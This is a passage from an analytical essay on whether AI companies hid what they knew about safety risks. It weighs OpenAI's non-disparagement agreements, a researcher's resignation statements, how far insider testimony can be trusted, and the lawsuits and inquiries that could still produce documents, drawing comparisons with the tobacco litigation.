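The letter followed a dispute about what former employees were allowed to say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within a week of the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreements.

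Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave the company the power to take back shares. He could have signed them without reading every clause, so the signature alone doesn't prove that he lied. In 2025 a former employee, who by then worked for Anthropic, told the court in Musk's case that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew.

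Somebody at OpenAI must have intended the non-disparagement terms to stop criticism, because they had no other purpose. But they covered all criticism, and a company with no dangers to hide might still want such terms to protect its reputation. Competition doesn't justify them, since OpenAI dropped them within days without visible harm to its research. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, though it said it had never tied them to vested shares. In July 2024, it promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

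Until May 2024, the terms meant that a former OpenAI employee who had seen something alarming could lose a fortune by saying so. The lack of public complaints before then is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Dalmacija Danas (*Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*) and Yeniçağ (*Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*) published his resignation post in translation. In it, he gave a different explanation for each company. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they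 had to get there first.

Coxon was describing something close to indifference at OpenAI and a competitive trap at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected competition to make it cut corners. He also complained that people used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, part of the trap is motivated reasoning, because people who want to keep building have a reason to assume the worst about their rivals.

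Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, a claim that resembles the tobacco pattern. He named nobody and published no messages, and an executive who sounds calmer in public isn't necessarily lying. But internal documents could confirm or disprove the gap he describes.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was less restrained. He replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. The admission is more credible because it embarrassed his employer, and it leaves him little to hide about his own views.

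Coxon gave up Anthropic shares to speak, leaving after four months, two months before the first would have vested. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he may have lost less than the headlines implied. Four months is also a short time to learn how a company makes decisions.

### How far can insiders be trusted?

People who resign and speak out aren't a random sample of employees. Suppose that 5% of a company's 1,000 employees think it is reckless and half of them say so publicly. The public would hear from 25 critics, the same number as if half of the employees thought so but only 5% of those dared to speak. The number of critics is therefore very weak evidence of what most employees think. Those who stay are no more representative, since they own shares and have chosen to continue.

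A former employee with a grievance has a reason to report the worst behaviour they saw, yet Leike, Campbell, Coxon and the signatories of the letter all described pressure or neglect. Only Murati described something that could amount to intent. This is some evidence against deliberate undermining of safety work inside these companies. It is much weaker evidence about lobbying, because researchers seldom attend the meetings where executives decide which laws to fight.

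### Comparison with the tobacco evidence

So far the AI record contains much less than the three-part proof against the cigarette companies.

| Part of the proof | On corporate form and money | On safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Brockman's notes show that he preferred a for-profit | Founders and staff privately believe the danger is real, but many also say so publicly |
| Contradictory claims | Assurances of support for the nonprofit may have misled Musk | Murati's testimony and Coxon's unnamed executives |
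| Coordinated plan | The founders discussed a for-profit among themselves | None has come to light |

The exhibits include messages between leaders of different companies. Gold and Delouya mention texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. That plan to acquire a rival had nothing to do with defeating a rule.

The record can't show whether companies privately accepted the value of laws they fought in public. The most useful documents would be companies' instructions to lobbyists about California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and any advice safety staff gave executives before those instructions went out. Musk's lawyers had little reason to request these in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The documents they did obtain came mainly from OpenAI, with few from Meta, Google or Andreessen Horowitz.

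Heath (2026) read thousands of pages of unsealed evidence for *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, but the number of pages matters less than what the lawyers were looking for. Suppose there was a 40% chance that OpenAI had deliberately undermined a safety law, and that a search aimed at its corporate structure would expose this 20% of the time if it had. Finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 35%. A search of its lobbying files could lower it much further, or prove the charge.

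### What could still come out

Several proceedings could produce such a search.

| Proceeding | Status in December 2026 | Documents it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's appeal | He has said he will take the case to the Ninth Circuit | Few new ones, unless the court orders another trial |
| State attorneys general | California and Delaware approved OpenAI's conversion in October 2025 and can still enforce its conditions | Board minutes, and records of how the nonprofit supervises safety |
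| Federal Trade Commission | An official confirmed an industry-wide investigation in September, and such inquiries often last more than a year | Test results, incident reports and internal drafts of public claims about safety |
| Congressional inquiries | Democrats have promised them for 2027, after they take control in January | Lobbying instructions, incident records and messages between companies |
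| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Still pending in a California court | Safety tests of ChatGPT, and decisions about when to release it |

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide brought the Raine case in 2025, alleging that OpenAI had failed to protect vulnerable users. The case concerns a narrower danger than catastrophe, but a court would have to examine what the company knew about its product and how it responded, which Musk's trial never required.

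The attorneys general have particular power over OpenAI because a charity still controls it. Other states can investigate companies for misleading consumers, and Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues. The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over documents, but it normally keeps them confidential unless it brings a case, so an investigation that ends without one could reveal nothing new to the public.

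Congress can publish the documents it obtains, as a House committee did in 1998 when it released about 39,000 documents that tobacco companies had claimed were privileged. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats' plans include oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas there would be. But some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a single panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. If an inquiry covers only safety incidents, Congress might never request the lobbying files, which are the most likely place to find out whether a company fought a rule it privately thought would work.
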